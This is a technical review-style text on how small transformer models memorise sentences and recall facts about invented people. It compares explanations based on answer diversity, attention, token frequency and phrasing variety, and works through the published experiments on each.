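Wang and colleagues leave attention sinks to future work. Sinks are unnecessary in their linear model because all of its attention weights can be small in the same prompt. Sinks also contribute little to the prediction, so they are compatible with the weaker claim that tokens with diverse answers have little influence on it, however much attention they receive.

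### Weight, length or both

A test of this weaker claim could use the attention weight multiplied by the length of the value vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues recommend. By this measure, punctuation in BERT generally contributed little, as did the separators. The result for separators agrees with an earlier finding by Clark and colleagues (2019) that changing BERT's attention to them hardly affects its predictions.

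Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the product on word alignment. They trained a German-to-English translation model, used its attention to match German words with their English counterparts, and compared the matches with a reference alignment. The product gave more accurate alignments than the weights alone.

But the product of weight and length tests only the reference state, not how training divides a token's influence between the two. Large products for informative tokens would show that the model relies on them, as any good predictor must. Wang and colleagues' distinctive claim is that attention itself follows diversity, and only the weights can show whether it does. If their conserved quantity held in a real model, and all tokens started near zero, then weight, length and product would all rank the tokens in the same order, but in BERT and GPT-2 they don't.

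The length of a value vector also doesn't indicate its direction. A long vector that raises every answer's score equally doesn't change the probabilities, and two long vectors can cancel each other out. Attention to an earlier answer can even lower that answer's score, as Yan and Jia found with lists of cities. For factual recall, a more informative measure is how much a token's weighted value vector changes the score of "Kentucky" relative to "Arizona". Chughtai and colleagues used a similar measure to find subject and relation heads. It captures only the direct effect, since later layers can transform a head's output.

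### Attention in memorised text

Some heads favour rare tokens. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, looked for the parts of GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, that help it recite whole paragraphs of its training data. Memorisation involved many layers and components, but one head in a low layer appeared especially important.

*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* ranks the 50 tokens at the start of each paragraph from rarest to most common in its collection of text. It then measures how much attention each head gives to tokens of each rank when the model produces its first new token. One low-layer head had the strongest preference for rare tokens. The paper suggests that the model may identify a paragraph by its set of rare words and use that set to look up the rest.

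This fits a theory in which distinctive tokens attract attention, but it doesn't separate rarity from diversity any better than the biographies do. A rare word narrows down which paragraph the model is reading, and it also tends to have few continuations because it occurs rarely. Comparing equally rare words, some that appear in only one paragraph and others in several, would help separate the two effects here too.

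The head may also matter less for other memorised text. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier found in *Guess or Recall?* (2026) that 54% of the samples in the GPT-Neo study were computer code, whose strict syntax makes much of it predictable. They studied Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, using 64-token passages from the training data, and counted a passage as memorised if the model reproduced the second half exactly when given the first.

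Dentan and colleagues trained small image-recognition networks to sort these passages using only the models' attention weights. They tried 54 ways of dividing the passages into categories and looked for the one that the networks could learn best. The winner had three:

- passages that the model hadn't memorised,
- passages it could largely guess, because the second half repeats or continues a pattern from the first, and
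- passages it had to recall.

The F1 score, which combines the share of correct labels with the share of cases found, was at least 89% for each category. An earlier scheme that separated passages by how often they occurred in the training data scored 65% in its worst category.

The networks relied on different layers for the two kinds of memorised passage. For guessed passages, they relied mainly on attention in the low layers, peaking at layer 6 of 36 in the largest model. In these low layers, tokens attended to earlier occurrences of the same sequence. For recalled passages, the most useful information was in the highest layers, where each token attended mainly to the few tokens just before it.

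Other evidence supports the role of the high layers. In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution* (2025), Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal bypassed attention in different layers to test its effect on memorisation. Dentan and colleagues report that, in these experiments, bypassing attention in the highest layers reduced exact recitation while preserving the models' general performance.

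Distance therefore matters in recalled text, whereas Wang and colleagues' one-layer model ignores word order. Dentan and colleagues also observed strong attention to line breaks, which can precede almost anything. They attribute this to line breaks helping to locate a token's position in the text.

The study by Dentan and colleagues is limited as evidence about factual recall because it covers only exact recitation, in one family of models, and leaves out the feed-forward layers. They also did not change any attention weights, so their results show which attention patterns distinguish the categories but not which patterns cause the recitation.

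### What an average hides

Wang and colleagues averaged attention across the layers of their multi-layer models and reported one figure for the name tokens and one for the template tokens. They used these figures to argue that varied training text shifts attention towards names. Such figures can hide differences between layers and among the tokens in each group.

Averaging attention across heads can hide a specialised head. If one of 144 heads gives a rare token 90% of its attention and the others give it 1% each, the average is 1.6%. The near-zero correlation between frequency and attention in BERT is also an average over 144 heads, so it doesn't rule out a head like the one in GPT-Neo. Averaging across layers similarly blends the attention in low layers for guessed passages with the attention in high layers for recalled ones.

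Averaging attention over tokens favours the shorter part of a prompt. If a three-token name receives 30% of the attention and a 45-token template receives 70%, the average is 10% per name token and 1.6% per template token. By this measure the name gets about six times as much attention as the template, although the template gets more than twice as much in total.

Attention sinks can distort the comparison further. The sample biographies that Wang and colleagues print all begin with the person's name, so unless a marker precedes it, the first token is part of the name ("Sam"). Any attention this token receives only because it comes first then counts as attention to the subject. Leaving out the first token, or putting a neutral sentence before the biography, would show how much of the total this explains.

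Multiplying a token's average weight by its average value length can misstate its average contribution, because the two can vary in opposite directions. A token might have a weight of 0.9 and a value length of 0.1 in one head, and a weight of 0.1 and a length of 9 in another. Its contributions are 0.09 and 0.9, which average to about 0.5, but multiplying the average weight of 0.5 by the average length of 4.55 gives about 2.3, more than four times too much.

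## Memorising a sentence without learning the fact

A model that correctly completes "Sam C. Mowdy's academic home was" may have learned where Mowdy studied, or only what comes after those exact words. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) define knowledge as information about the training data that a model stores independently of the original wording. A model that only remembers the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" has memorised a particular training example without learning the fact.

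Testing a model on new phrasings shows whether it has learned a fact or only memorised a sentence. Zucchet and colleagues randomly split their sentence templates into training and test sets, with a different split for each invented person. Training includes every template but never pairs a person with their own test templates, so the model can't answer by reciting a memorised sentence. They also calculate the loss of a model that has learned how common each answer is but nothing about individuals. This baseline equals the entropy of the answers, which is 5.70 for 300 equally common universities. A model with a lower loss must have learned something about particular people.

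### One biography or five

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) introduced the kind of invented biography that both Zucchet's team and Wang and colleagues use. Wang and colleagues pre-train on 100,000 of their 120,000 people and keep the rest for later experiments. Each biography gives the five attributes in random order. Each attribute has 100 templates, ranging from the plain "academic home was" to a sentence about twelve bottles of Bordeaux from the year the university's library expanded.

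Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B were trained on one biography per person, on five, or on a number that varied at random. For the test, the models filled in the answers in three more biographies of each person. First-token accuracy is the share of answers for which the model gives the correct first token the highest probability.

| Model | Biographies per person | First token, training text | First token, new biographies | Whole answer, training text | Whole answer, new biographies |
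|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1 | 95.8% | 15.4% | 8.9% | 2.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 | 95.4% | 94.7% | 81.9% | 81.3% |
| Pythia-160M | varying | 95.5% | 94.4% | 81.3% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 96.2% | 13.8% | 51.4% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5 | 95.8% | 95.1% | 83.9% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | varying | 96.0% | 95.3% | 83.7% | 83.2% |

With one biography per person, both models did little better than guessing on new biographies, scoring 13.8% and 15.4%. Allen-Zhu and Li give the accuracy of always guessing the most common first token: 8.3% for birthdays, 2.5% for birthplaces, 37% for universities, 4% for majors and 1.5% for employers, which averages 10.7%. The answer pools in the two datasets have the same sizes, so both scores are about three to five percentage points above guessing, though differences in how the models split words into tokens could change the gap.

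Chance repetition of templates can't explain the gap. If the test templates came at random from the same 100, a test sentence would repeat one of the person's training templates 1% of the time if the person had one biography and about 5% if they had five.

The whole-answer scores are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues state that all the models memorised their training samples, but Pythia trained on one biography per person completed only 8.9% of the answers in its own training text. It had memorised only how the answers begin. The contrast between memorisation and knowledge is therefore clearest for first tokens.

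In the third condition, the number of biographies per person follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of five. The dataset has 600,449 biographies, an average of six per person, so everyone may have one biography plus a random number of extras. About 670 people would then have only one, and the models could fail on all of them without visibly changing the average. Separate scores for these people would show whether each person needs several biographies or it is enough that most other people have several.

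### The explanation from answer diversity

Wang and colleagues explain the benefit of extra biographies in four steps:

1. Each template occurs with a larger and more even set of answers.
2. This raises the Diversity Index of the template's words, so they receive less attention.
3. The model relies more on the name.
4. The name is the same in every phrasing, so the model gives the same answer in every phrasing.

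The evidence comes from comparing attention in the trained models on the same example biography. Models trained on five biographies per person, or on a varying number, gave more attention to the name on average than models trained on one per person. This shift matches the prediction, but the comparison covers only one person's biography and can't show whether the shift caused the better generalisation or resulted from it.

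The third step also depends on the type of attention. Softmax weights sum to one, so lowering the weight on the template must raise the total weight on other tokens, such as the name. In the theory's linear attention, a smaller weight for "home" increases the name's influence only relative to the template.

### Five biographies add few new answers

The first step looks doubtful given the number of possible answers. With 100,000 people and 100 templates per attribute, one biography per person already gives each template about 1,000 people. Wang and colleagues based their answer pools on *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), which used 100 majors, 200 cities, 263 companies and 300 universities. A thousand people are enough for each template to appear with nearly all the answers for its attribute.

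The table shows the expected values for a single template if people, answers and templates are matched at random.

| Attribute | Possible answers | Distinct answers, one biography | Distinct answers, five biographies | Concentration, one biography | Concentration, five biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.0110 | 0.0102 |
| Birthplace | 200 | 199 | 200 | 0.0060 | 0.0052 |
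| Employer | 263 | 257 | 263 | 0.0048 | 0.0040 |
| University | 300 | 289 | 300 | 0.0043 | 0.0035 |

Five times as much text adds about eleven universities, six employers, one city and no majors. Concentration falls slightly because the answers are spread more evenly. Based on the growth rates for the start of training, this would slow the template words' gain in attention by 4% to 13%, which is small compared with the jump in accuracy from 15% to 95%.

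Birthdays are an exception only if whole dates are counted. There are 67,200 possible dates, so the number of distinct dates per template rises from about 990 to 4,700. A model predicts a date in pieces, though, starting with the month, and 1,000 people cover the 12 months many times over. The difference for universities is also smaller when only first tokens are compared, because 115 of the 300 names begin with "University of". The concentration of first tokens for universities is about 0.15 in both conditions.

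The statistics for names don't change either. If Mowdy's surname is unique, it occurs in 5 of 500,000 sentences with one biography per person and in 25 of 2.5 million with five, so its share of the text is the same. Its five answers are also the same. The difference is that each attribute of a person is phrased in almost five ways instead of one. Neither the frequency nor the answer distribution of any single token reflects this.

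The one-layer model also has no obvious way to memorise a sentence without learning the fact. About 1,000 people share each template, so the template's columns can't hold all their universities. If every surname were unique, the support for "Kentucky" would have to be in the columns for Mowdy's name, and it would carry over to any other university template.

People may well share surnames. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* used only 1,000 surnames, which would mean about 100 people per surname in a population of 100,000. When people share parts of their names, a model that only adds up support must get some facts wrong, as the example of Ann Lee and Bob Ray showed. But it would make the same mistakes in familiar and new phrasings. To be right in one phrasing and wrong in another, a model has to store something about the combination of name and template.

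### Separating answers from phrasings

The most direct check would be to calculate each template word's Diversity Index in both datasets and compare the change in the index with the change in the word's attention. If attention changes a lot while the index barely changes, something other than the index is responsible for the shift in attention.

A stronger test would vary the number of people as well as the number of biographies, while keeping the 100 templates.

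| People | Biographies each | People per template | Phrasings per person | Pythia's first-token accuracy on new biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 15.4% |
| 100,000 | 5 | 4,900 | 5 | 94.7% |
| 20,000 | 5 | 980 | 5 | untested |
| 500,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 1 | untested |

In the dataset with 20,000 people, template words have almost the same frequency and answers as in the first row, but each person appears in about five phrasings. Accuracy should stay low if answer diversity is what matters, but be high if the number of phrasings per person is. The dataset with 500,000 people reverses the comparison. A small model may not learn so many people well, so the result would be informative only if its accuracy on the training text stayed near 95%. Training on both datasets is useful partly because the frequency of each name also changes.

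### Whether the name alone gives the answer

Allen-Zhu and Li had offered a different explanation in 2023. Their basic dataset has one biography for each of 100,000 people. Each biography has six sentences in a fixed order, and only the first gives the person's full name. They pre-trained a small GPT-2 model on the biographies, then trained it further on questions and answers about half the people. They tested it on the same kinds of question about the other half.

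| Biographies in pre-training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings, shuffled | 96.6% |

The model trained on a single biography per person, in fixed order, predicted more than 99% of first tokens correctly in its training text. A larger model of 682 million parameters, trained on each biography 1,350 times, still answered almost no questions correctly about the other half of the people.

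The jump from 4.4% to 70% is hard to explain by answer diversity. Each person keeps the same six sentences, and only their order changes. If we count each sentence separately, as the one-layer theory does, reordering doesn't change answer diversity, because every template word has the same answers in the same proportions in both datasets.

Allen-Zhu and Li argue that a model trained on unvaried biographies links an attribute to the preceding text instead of the name. If a biography always gives the birthday and university before the employer, the model can learn that someone born on October 2, 1996 who went to MIT works for Meta. This is enough to predict the training text but doesn't help answer a question that contains only the name. Shuffling and rewording the biographies makes these shortcuts unreliable, but the name still predicts the attribute.

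They tested this by probing, which means training a simple classifier to read information from a model's internal states. They fed biographies to the frozen pre-trained model, allowing only a small adjustment to its token vectors, and took the final layer's state just before each of the six attributes. They then trained a linear classifier to predict all six attributes from each state.

With one biography in fixed order, the classifier predicted the employer correctly only about 2% of the time until the position immediately before the employer's name, where accuracy rose to nearly 100%. With five reworded and shuffled biographies, it predicted all six attributes almost perfectly from the first position, before any of them had appeared.

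One of their datasets closely resembles the one-biography condition of Wang and colleagues, with a single random order and the full name in every sentence. The classifier identified the birth month at the first position 59% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. The birthday is the next item in about a sixth of biographies, but even if the classifier was right in all of those, it was also right in about half of the rest. So even a single biography can make some attributes readable early.

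But the first position comes after the opening words of a memorised sentence, so the classifier may depend on those words as well as on the name. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore ran a second probe in which the model saw only the full name between a start and an end marker. Across the datasets, accuracy on this probe closely tracked accuracy on the questions. This supports their view that a model can answer new questions about a person to the extent that it has linked the attributes directly to the name.

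Extra biographies of other people also help. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each. They then asked questions about the original people, who still had one biography each, and accuracy rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Probing showed that the model had linked the original people's attributes more directly to their names. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect, so the extra text has to resemble the biographies. This result suggests that the people with just one biography in the Poisson condition may have benefited from everyone else's.

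The two explanations are partly compatible. To recall the university from "Mowdy", the model needs a vector at that position that contains the university, and it needs to attend to that position. The explanations differ on whether varied text first changes the attention or the vector. Recording attention and probe accuracy at regular intervals during training would show whether the model starts attending to names before or after their vectors contain the attributes.

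### Facts in an artificial language

Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, varied the phrasing of facts while keeping their total exposure nearly constant. They trained small four-layer transformers on 50-token sequences. Each sequence contained one of 100 facts, each a source token paired with a target token, among background tokens from a vocabulary of three.

Ten templates determined where the fact appeared, which patterns the background tokens followed, or both. Each fact appeared in 10% to 90% of the templates. In the test, the model saw the first half of a sequence, including the source token, and had to produce the target token in the second half. Some test sequences used templates that had never contained that fact.

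With templates they had already seen for a fact, the models eventually reached perfect accuracy at every level of diversity. With new ones, the results depended on how the templates differed:

- If only the positions varied, models that had seen each fact in one or two templates made severe errors, and further training helped little.
- If only the background patterns varied, low diversity merely delayed learning slightly. The fact was always in the same place, which gave the models a reliable cue.
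- If both varied, low diversity again caused failure.

The most varied data also took longer to learn, so intermediate diversity gave the best results after 3,000 training steps. By 16,000 steps, the models trained on the most varied data had caught up.

In the version where only positions vary, all templates use the same three background tokens with the same statistics, so each of these tokens occurs with all 100 answers at every level of template diversity. Their answer distributions, and therefore their answer diversity, stay the same while recall on new templates goes from failure to success. The theory of Wang and colleagues ignores word order, and none of its quantities would differ between these datasets.

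Behnia and colleagues also tested whether better attention alone is enough for factual recall. Using the version in which both features vary, they trained a model with each fact in a single template while replacing its attention patterns with those of a model trained on highly varied data. The new model put facts in the right positions almost perfectly, but it still didn't produce the right facts in new templates.

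Recall improved only when the output matrix, which turns the final vectors into scores for each token, was also copied. Copying that matrix alone didn't work either. In these tiny models, at least, attending to the right tokens is not enough for factual recall. This weakens the argument that more attention on names leads to consistent answers. However, the facts have no relations, so the models never had to distinguish a person's university from their employer.

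### Learning a fact without learning to retrieve it

A model that fails on a new phrasing may still have stored the fact. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of Pythia-410M on the capitals of invented countries, in two stages. In the first stage, one copy saw 1,000 facts only as statements, while the other saw the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. In the second stage, both saw 1,000 new facts, all as statements. Any difference in how well they recalled the new facts therefore had to come from the first stage.

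| Prompt about a new fact | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |

Only the first of these prompts matches a form from training. Both models had learned the new facts equally well in that form, but one of them could not retrieve any through a list entry, even when trained four times as long in the second stage. The five forms helped on some prompts more than others, however, and accuracy on the last prompt fell.

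The earlier facts helped even when they were false or weren't about capitals. Average accuracy on the second and third prompts was 1% after training with statements only, 68% after training with false capitals and 94% after training with currencies. The first stage therefore taught the model something about the form of a request that it could apply to unrelated facts.

Jang and colleagues traced this to the internal state just before the answer, which they call the context state. Replacing a list entry's context state with the one from the matching statement raised the statements-only model's accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. A context state from a statement about a different country worked almost as well (95.1%), so the inserted state didn't simply contain the answer. The reverse replacement lowered accuracy on statements from 99.7% to 2.3%.

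They also shifted a model's context state while it trained on ordinary statements, moving it towards the state that a different form of request produces. After training, with no further intervention, the model's accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after normal training and 10% after a random shift.

These results make it harder to use new phrasings as a test of knowledge. The statements-only model gives almost none of the capitals when the prompt is a list entry, but changing one internal state recovers nearly all of them. Jang and colleagues used models already trained on ordinary text, and the size of the effect depends on that earlier training. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for instance, answered 60% of list entries without any intervention.

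Unfamiliar phrasing is less likely to explain the results on the biographies. In Wang and colleagues' one-biography condition, the model had seen every test template with about 1,000 other people. Allen-Zhu and Li also taught their model the form of each question with 50,000 people before testing it on the rest. When they mixed these questions into pre-training from the start, accuracy reached 86.6% with only one biography per person, but the same questions helped far less if they were introduced after the model had stored the biographies. This agrees with Jang and colleagues' finding that what a model has learned about a form of request affects how it stores new facts.

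Replacing the context state in a one-biography model would show whether its facts are missing or stored but hard to retrieve. The inserted state would have to come from a different person's memorised sentence, since a state from Mowdy's own sentence could already contain "Kentucky". If the model then completed a new sentence about Mowdy correctly, it had already stored the fact. Otherwise, the fact may be tied to the wording of the original biography, as Allen-Zhu and Li propose.

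## Wrong answers that fit the question but not the subject

A model asked for the capital of France may answer "Madrid", which reflects the word "capital" but not "France". *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* shows that a model can go through a relation-only stage during training, when it makes such errors because it predicts from the relation ("capital") without using the subject ("France").

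### A stage in which the subject doesn't count

The paper follows gradient descent in a one-layer model with linear attention, using the prompts described earlier, in which a subject and a relation appear among irrelevant tokens. Support and attention for the relation tokens grow first, while those for all other tokens stay close to zero. For a time, the model therefore gives each answer a probability equal to its share of all facts with that relation. With 200 countries, it would give "Paris" a probability of 0.5% as the capital of France, the same as "Madrid". Later in training, the subject starts to affect the prediction, and the loss then falls to zero.

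The proof assumes that token vectors don't overlap, that no two relations share an answer, that all subject-relation pairs are equally common, and that training starts from small enough values. For S subjects, R relations, at most D answers per relation and prompts of T tokens, it also requires

S ≥ 8R√(2D) and at least 4R√(2D) × T different irrelevant tokens.

The first condition makes each relation token much more common than each subject token. The second keeps every irrelevant token rare.

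The accompanying experiment used 16 subjects and 4 relations with 8 answers each, so 32 answers in all. The proof would need 128 subjects, but the stages still appeared with 16.

| Stage | Loss | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start: all answers equally likely | ln 32 = 3.47 | 3% |
| Plateau: prediction from the relation only | ln 8 = 2.08 | 12.5% |
| End: prediction from relation and subject | 0 | 100% |

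A softmax attention head with overlapping random vectors went through a similar plateau, during which it assigned almost all of its probability to answers of the right kind but did not yet distinguish the subjects.

### Relation tokens lead because they are frequent

The early growth rate derived above for Wang and colleagues' model also applies to this experiment. It multiplies a token's frequency by √(concentration − 1/N), where N is the number of possible answers. The figures below leave out the learning rates, which are the same for both kinds of token. They are based on the assumption that the eight answers to each relation are equally common.

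| Token | Share of prompts | Distinct answers | √(concentration − 1/32) | Early growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A relation | 1/4 | 8 | 0.306 | 0.077 |
| A subject | 1/16 | 4 | 0.468 | 0.029 |

The relation token is four times as common as the subject, so its rate is 2.6 times as high, even though it has twice as many answers. If only diversity mattered, the subject would gain attention first.

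Because growth is exponential, this lead matters more when training starts from smaller values and the weights have further to grow. A subject's attention weight grows 3.9-fold in the time a relation's grows 100-fold, and 22-fold in the time a relation's grows 10,000-fold. This may be why the experiment showed clear stages with far fewer subjects than the proof requires.

In general, the relation's rate divided by the subject's is

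(S/R) × √((R − 1)/(D − 1)).

With 128 subjects the ratio would be 21, and the proof's first condition guarantees a ratio above 11 whenever there are at least two relations. The relation leads whenever there are more subjects than relations, because a relation can't have more distinct answers than there are subjects.

With 4 subjects and 16 relations, the order would reverse, with 0.054 for subjects and 0.030 for relations. The model would first learn which answers go with France and ignore the question, so it might name the euro when asked for the capital. The paper allows for different behaviour when subjects don't greatly outnumber relations. In ordinary text, subjects usually do greatly outnumber relations, so errors like "Madrid" are the kind to expect early in training.

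### The plateau in larger models

Zucchet and colleagues found the same pattern in an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters. They trained it on biographies of invented people with six attributes each, and wrote a new biography every time a person appeared. In the default setting, with 64,000 people, the model saw about 32 biographies of each person.

Training had three phases. The model first learned quickly how common each answer was. Its loss then plateaued at the level of a model with no information about individuals. Finally, it began to learn which attributes each individual had. The same phases appeared with different learning rates, weight decays, batch sizes and model sizes. They also appeared in a recurrent network, which has no attention layers, so competition for attention can't be the only cause.

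The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, which Zucchet and colleagues varied from 4,000 to 256,000. The plateau could mean that gradient descent is stuck where the loss is nearly flat, or that the model needs several biographies of a person to learn that the attributes belong to that person. The researchers take the near-proportionality as support for the second explanation.

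But slow gradient descent would produce the same proportionality. In the 16-subject experiment, the average push on each of France's four answers is 1/4 − 1/32 = 0.219 at the start, and it has the same value, 1/4 × (1 − 1/8), once the model has learned the relations. The subject's support therefore grows at a constant rate throughout the plateau, although the loss barely moves. That rate is proportional to the subject's frequency, so doubling the number of subjects halves the rate and makes the plateau last twice as long.

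This calculation treats each person's name as one token, whereas Zucchet and colleagues drew first and middle names from a list of 900 and surnames from a list of 1,000. Adding people makes the answers for each of these names more even, because more people share the name, but it doesn't make any name rarer. The average push for a surname then shrinks with the square root of the number of people. If models learned about people one name token at a time, 64 times as many people should lengthen the plateau about eightfold under plain gradient descent. A plateau that grows nearly 64-fold suggests instead that the model first combines the parts of a name and then learns about the person. The theory of Wang and colleagues leaves out this combining step.

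### Training with borrowed attention

To find out what changes during the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues trained a reference model and saved copies of it along the way. They then restarted training from the original parameters, but used the attention weights from one saved copy throughout.

With attention copied from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Attention copied from later in the plateau helped more than attention from earlier in it, so attention must improve during the plateau even though the loss doesn't. Behnia and colleagues found that copied attention failed to produce recall in new templates, but their model saw each fact in only one template. Good attention speeds up learning from varied text, but the model still needs that variety to recall facts in new templates.

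Copies from steps 500 and 1,000 were an exception, because their attention was worse than that of an untrained model. At those steps, the reference model attended less to names and more to the words that express the relation. Its attention to names rose again during the plateau.

The growth rates predict this early preference for relation words. But in the linear model, attention to the relation doesn't slow learning about the subject. With softmax, attention to the relation takes attention away from the name, so the name's tokens receive a weaker training signal. This would explain why early attention is worse than none.

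Zucchet and colleagues point out that their measurements of attention to names are only correlational and do not account for the value vectors. The borrowing experiment is stronger evidence because it shows the effect of changing the attention.

### Some people more often than others

The plateau gets shorter, up to a point, when a few people appear much more often than the rest. Zucchet and colleagues made the frequency of the i-th person proportional to 1/i^α. The plateau was shortest for α between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of population size. At higher values of α it lengthened again, probably because the model overfitted to the most common people.

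Unequal frequencies become a drawback after the plateau, when the model learns most slowly about the rarest people. The team therefore trained first on a small group and then on everyone equally. With 128,000 people, the best such schedule reached 94.9% accuracy. A model trained only on 83,000 people scored 97.7% on them, equivalent to 63.3% across all 128,000.

The initial group seems to teach the model something it can use for other people, such as attending to names. In the theory of Wang and colleagues, each token has its own attention weight, so learning to attend to one surname doesn't help with another. The result doesn't refute the theory, because a group of 8,000 people would contain nearly all of the 1,000 surnames. Giving the first group surnames that nobody else has would test whether the learning transfers to new surnames or happens separately for each one.

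### The explanation from answer diversity

Wang and colleagues also observed a plateau, regardless of how many biographies each person had. They give two reasons for it. Template words occur more often than names, so the model learns their support first. The model then gives template words more attention because their answers are less diverse than those of names.

The first reason agrees with the growth rates. The second contradicts the paper's main text, and the explanation doesn't need it. In the 16-subject experiment, relations outweigh subjects even though relations have twice as many answers as subjects do.

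To check their account, Wang and colleagues gave the same test prompts to one model from the plateau and one from the end of training. For each template, they measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model's prediction in each response from an overall distribution, and averaged the results. The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical.

If the comparison is with the average prediction for that template, a model that ignores names has a divergence of zero, because it gives everyone the same prediction. If there are 100 equally common majors, a model that knows everyone's major has an average divergence of ln 100 ≈ 4.6. Wang and colleagues found that answers to the same template were more concentrated during the plateau, as this predicts.

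The check confirms that the model relies mainly on the template at this stage. It can't show why, because frequency, diversity and unfinished attention would each lead to the same result. One could test the role of frequency by writing so many templates that each is as rare as a surname. The growth rates predict that this would shorten the plateau or remove it.

### Confident answers about unknown people

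The relation-only stage produces wrong answers but not overconfident ones, so confident errors must have another cause. A model that uses only the relation and gives every capital a probability of 0.5% is well calibrated for the information it uses.

Zucchet and colleagues looked for such answers by testing their model on 16,000 people who were not in the training data. The best possible loss on these people is the level of the plateau. Shortly after the plateau ended, the model's loss on them rose above that level, which means it was giving high probabilities to wrong answers. At about the same time, it began to learn facts about the people in its training data. The model remained less confident about the new people than about those it had been trained on, so its confidence could help detect such errors.

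Storing frequencies can lead to this overconfidence. With 64,000 people and 1,000 surnames, about 64 people share each surname. If there are 200 equally common universities, these 64 people attended about 55 of them. A table built from this small sample gives the other 145 universities almost no probability for anyone with that surname. But surnames are unrelated to universities in this data, so a new person with that surname attended one of the 55 only 27% of the time.

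Real names carry some information about people. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that places "Kye Ji-Su" in South Korea because of the form of the name. This heuristic is often right, and a table of token frequencies would produce it. The paper also describes prompt bias, in which a fully trained model gives a relation-only answer, such as completing "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because London often follows "was born in".

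Saynova and colleagues show that such shortcuts also produce correct answers. They examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that researchers have often used to study recall. The model probably relied on a shortcut for 510 of them, and 365 were so obscure that it was unlikely to have memorised them. Accuracy therefore overstates how many facts a model has stored.

They then built separate sets of examples for recall, heuristics and guesses, with invented names in the heuristics examples. A model's answer counted as confident if it was among the top three for at least five paraphrases of the question. GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models gave confident answers about people who don't exist. For recalled facts, the middle feed-forward layers at the subject mattered most, as in the usual account. For heuristics and guesses, late feed-forward layers at the end of the prompt were critical.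 Studies that mix these cases may therefore blend two different mechanisms.

### Fine-tuning on little-known facts

A finished model can also rely on the relation instead of the subject. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) showed that this can happen when developers fine-tune a model to answer questions, even if the fine-tuning answers are all true and already present in the original training data. The effect depends on how well the model has stored those answers.

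Their one-layer model uses softmax attention, so more attention to the question words means less to the subject. Fine-tuning shifts attention towards whichever improves the prediction more. For a well-known person, this is usually the name. An obscure person's name gives the answer little support, so the question words help more because they at least favour common answers. The same question words appear with other subjects, so each example about an obscure person lowers the attention to every subject in that kind of question.

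Suppose the question words in "What is her occupation?" support "actor" over "dancer" by 2. One dancer is famous, and her name supports "dancer" over "actor" by 6. Another is obscure, and her name supports "dancer" by only 1. If the name gets a share a of the attention and the question words get the rest, the model is right when

a × (support from the name) > (1 − a) × 2.

The model answers correctly for the famous dancer when a, the attention to names, is above 0.25, and for the obscure one when it is above 0.67. If fine-tuning lowers a from 0.7 to 0.5, the model still answers correctly for the famous dancer but outputs "actor" for the obscure one, even though the knowledge is still in its parameters.

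Ghosal and colleagues tested this in a real model with questions about countries, sports and occupations. They kept only the questions whose answer was "USA", "soccer" or "actor" and split them into a well-known half and a little-known half. They fine-tuned the model on one half, then tested it on questions with other answers.

| Fine-tuning data | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 20.1% |
| Little-known half | 37.4% |
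| Well-known half | 44.5% |

Both kinds of training helped, probably because the model learned the format of the questions. But training on the little-known half helped less, and the gap was largest for less popular test questions. If training worked best on questions about as popular as the test questions, the little-known half would have helped more on the less popular ones. Llama-7B also attended less to the subject after training on the little-known half, as the theory predicts.

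Both halves had the same kinds of question with the same answers, so the question words' answers were equally diverse in both. Attention still differed, because the names already supported their answers more strongly in one half than in the other. A rule based only on the question words' answers would predict no difference. The result agrees with the softmax equation, in which a token gains attention if its support is more helpful than average.

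Frequency still matters because it largely determines how well a fact is stored. In simulations where each subject, relation and answer was one token, Ghosal and colleagues found that the gap shrank with longer pre-training and almost vanished when all subjects were about equally common. The gap appeared even when the model could complete every fact in its original format, so ordinary recall tests can miss the difference between weakly and strongly stored facts.

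Llama-7B scored 61.4% on history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, after training on the half of the facts most familiar to it. It scored 55.6% after training on the least familiar half and 58.8% after training on both halves, so adding true but unfamiliar facts lowered its score.

### Rare subjects and attention

Models tend to make more mistakes about less popular subjects. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found this pattern in 2023 when they tested Llama-2 on basketball players. Larger models did better on the less popular players.

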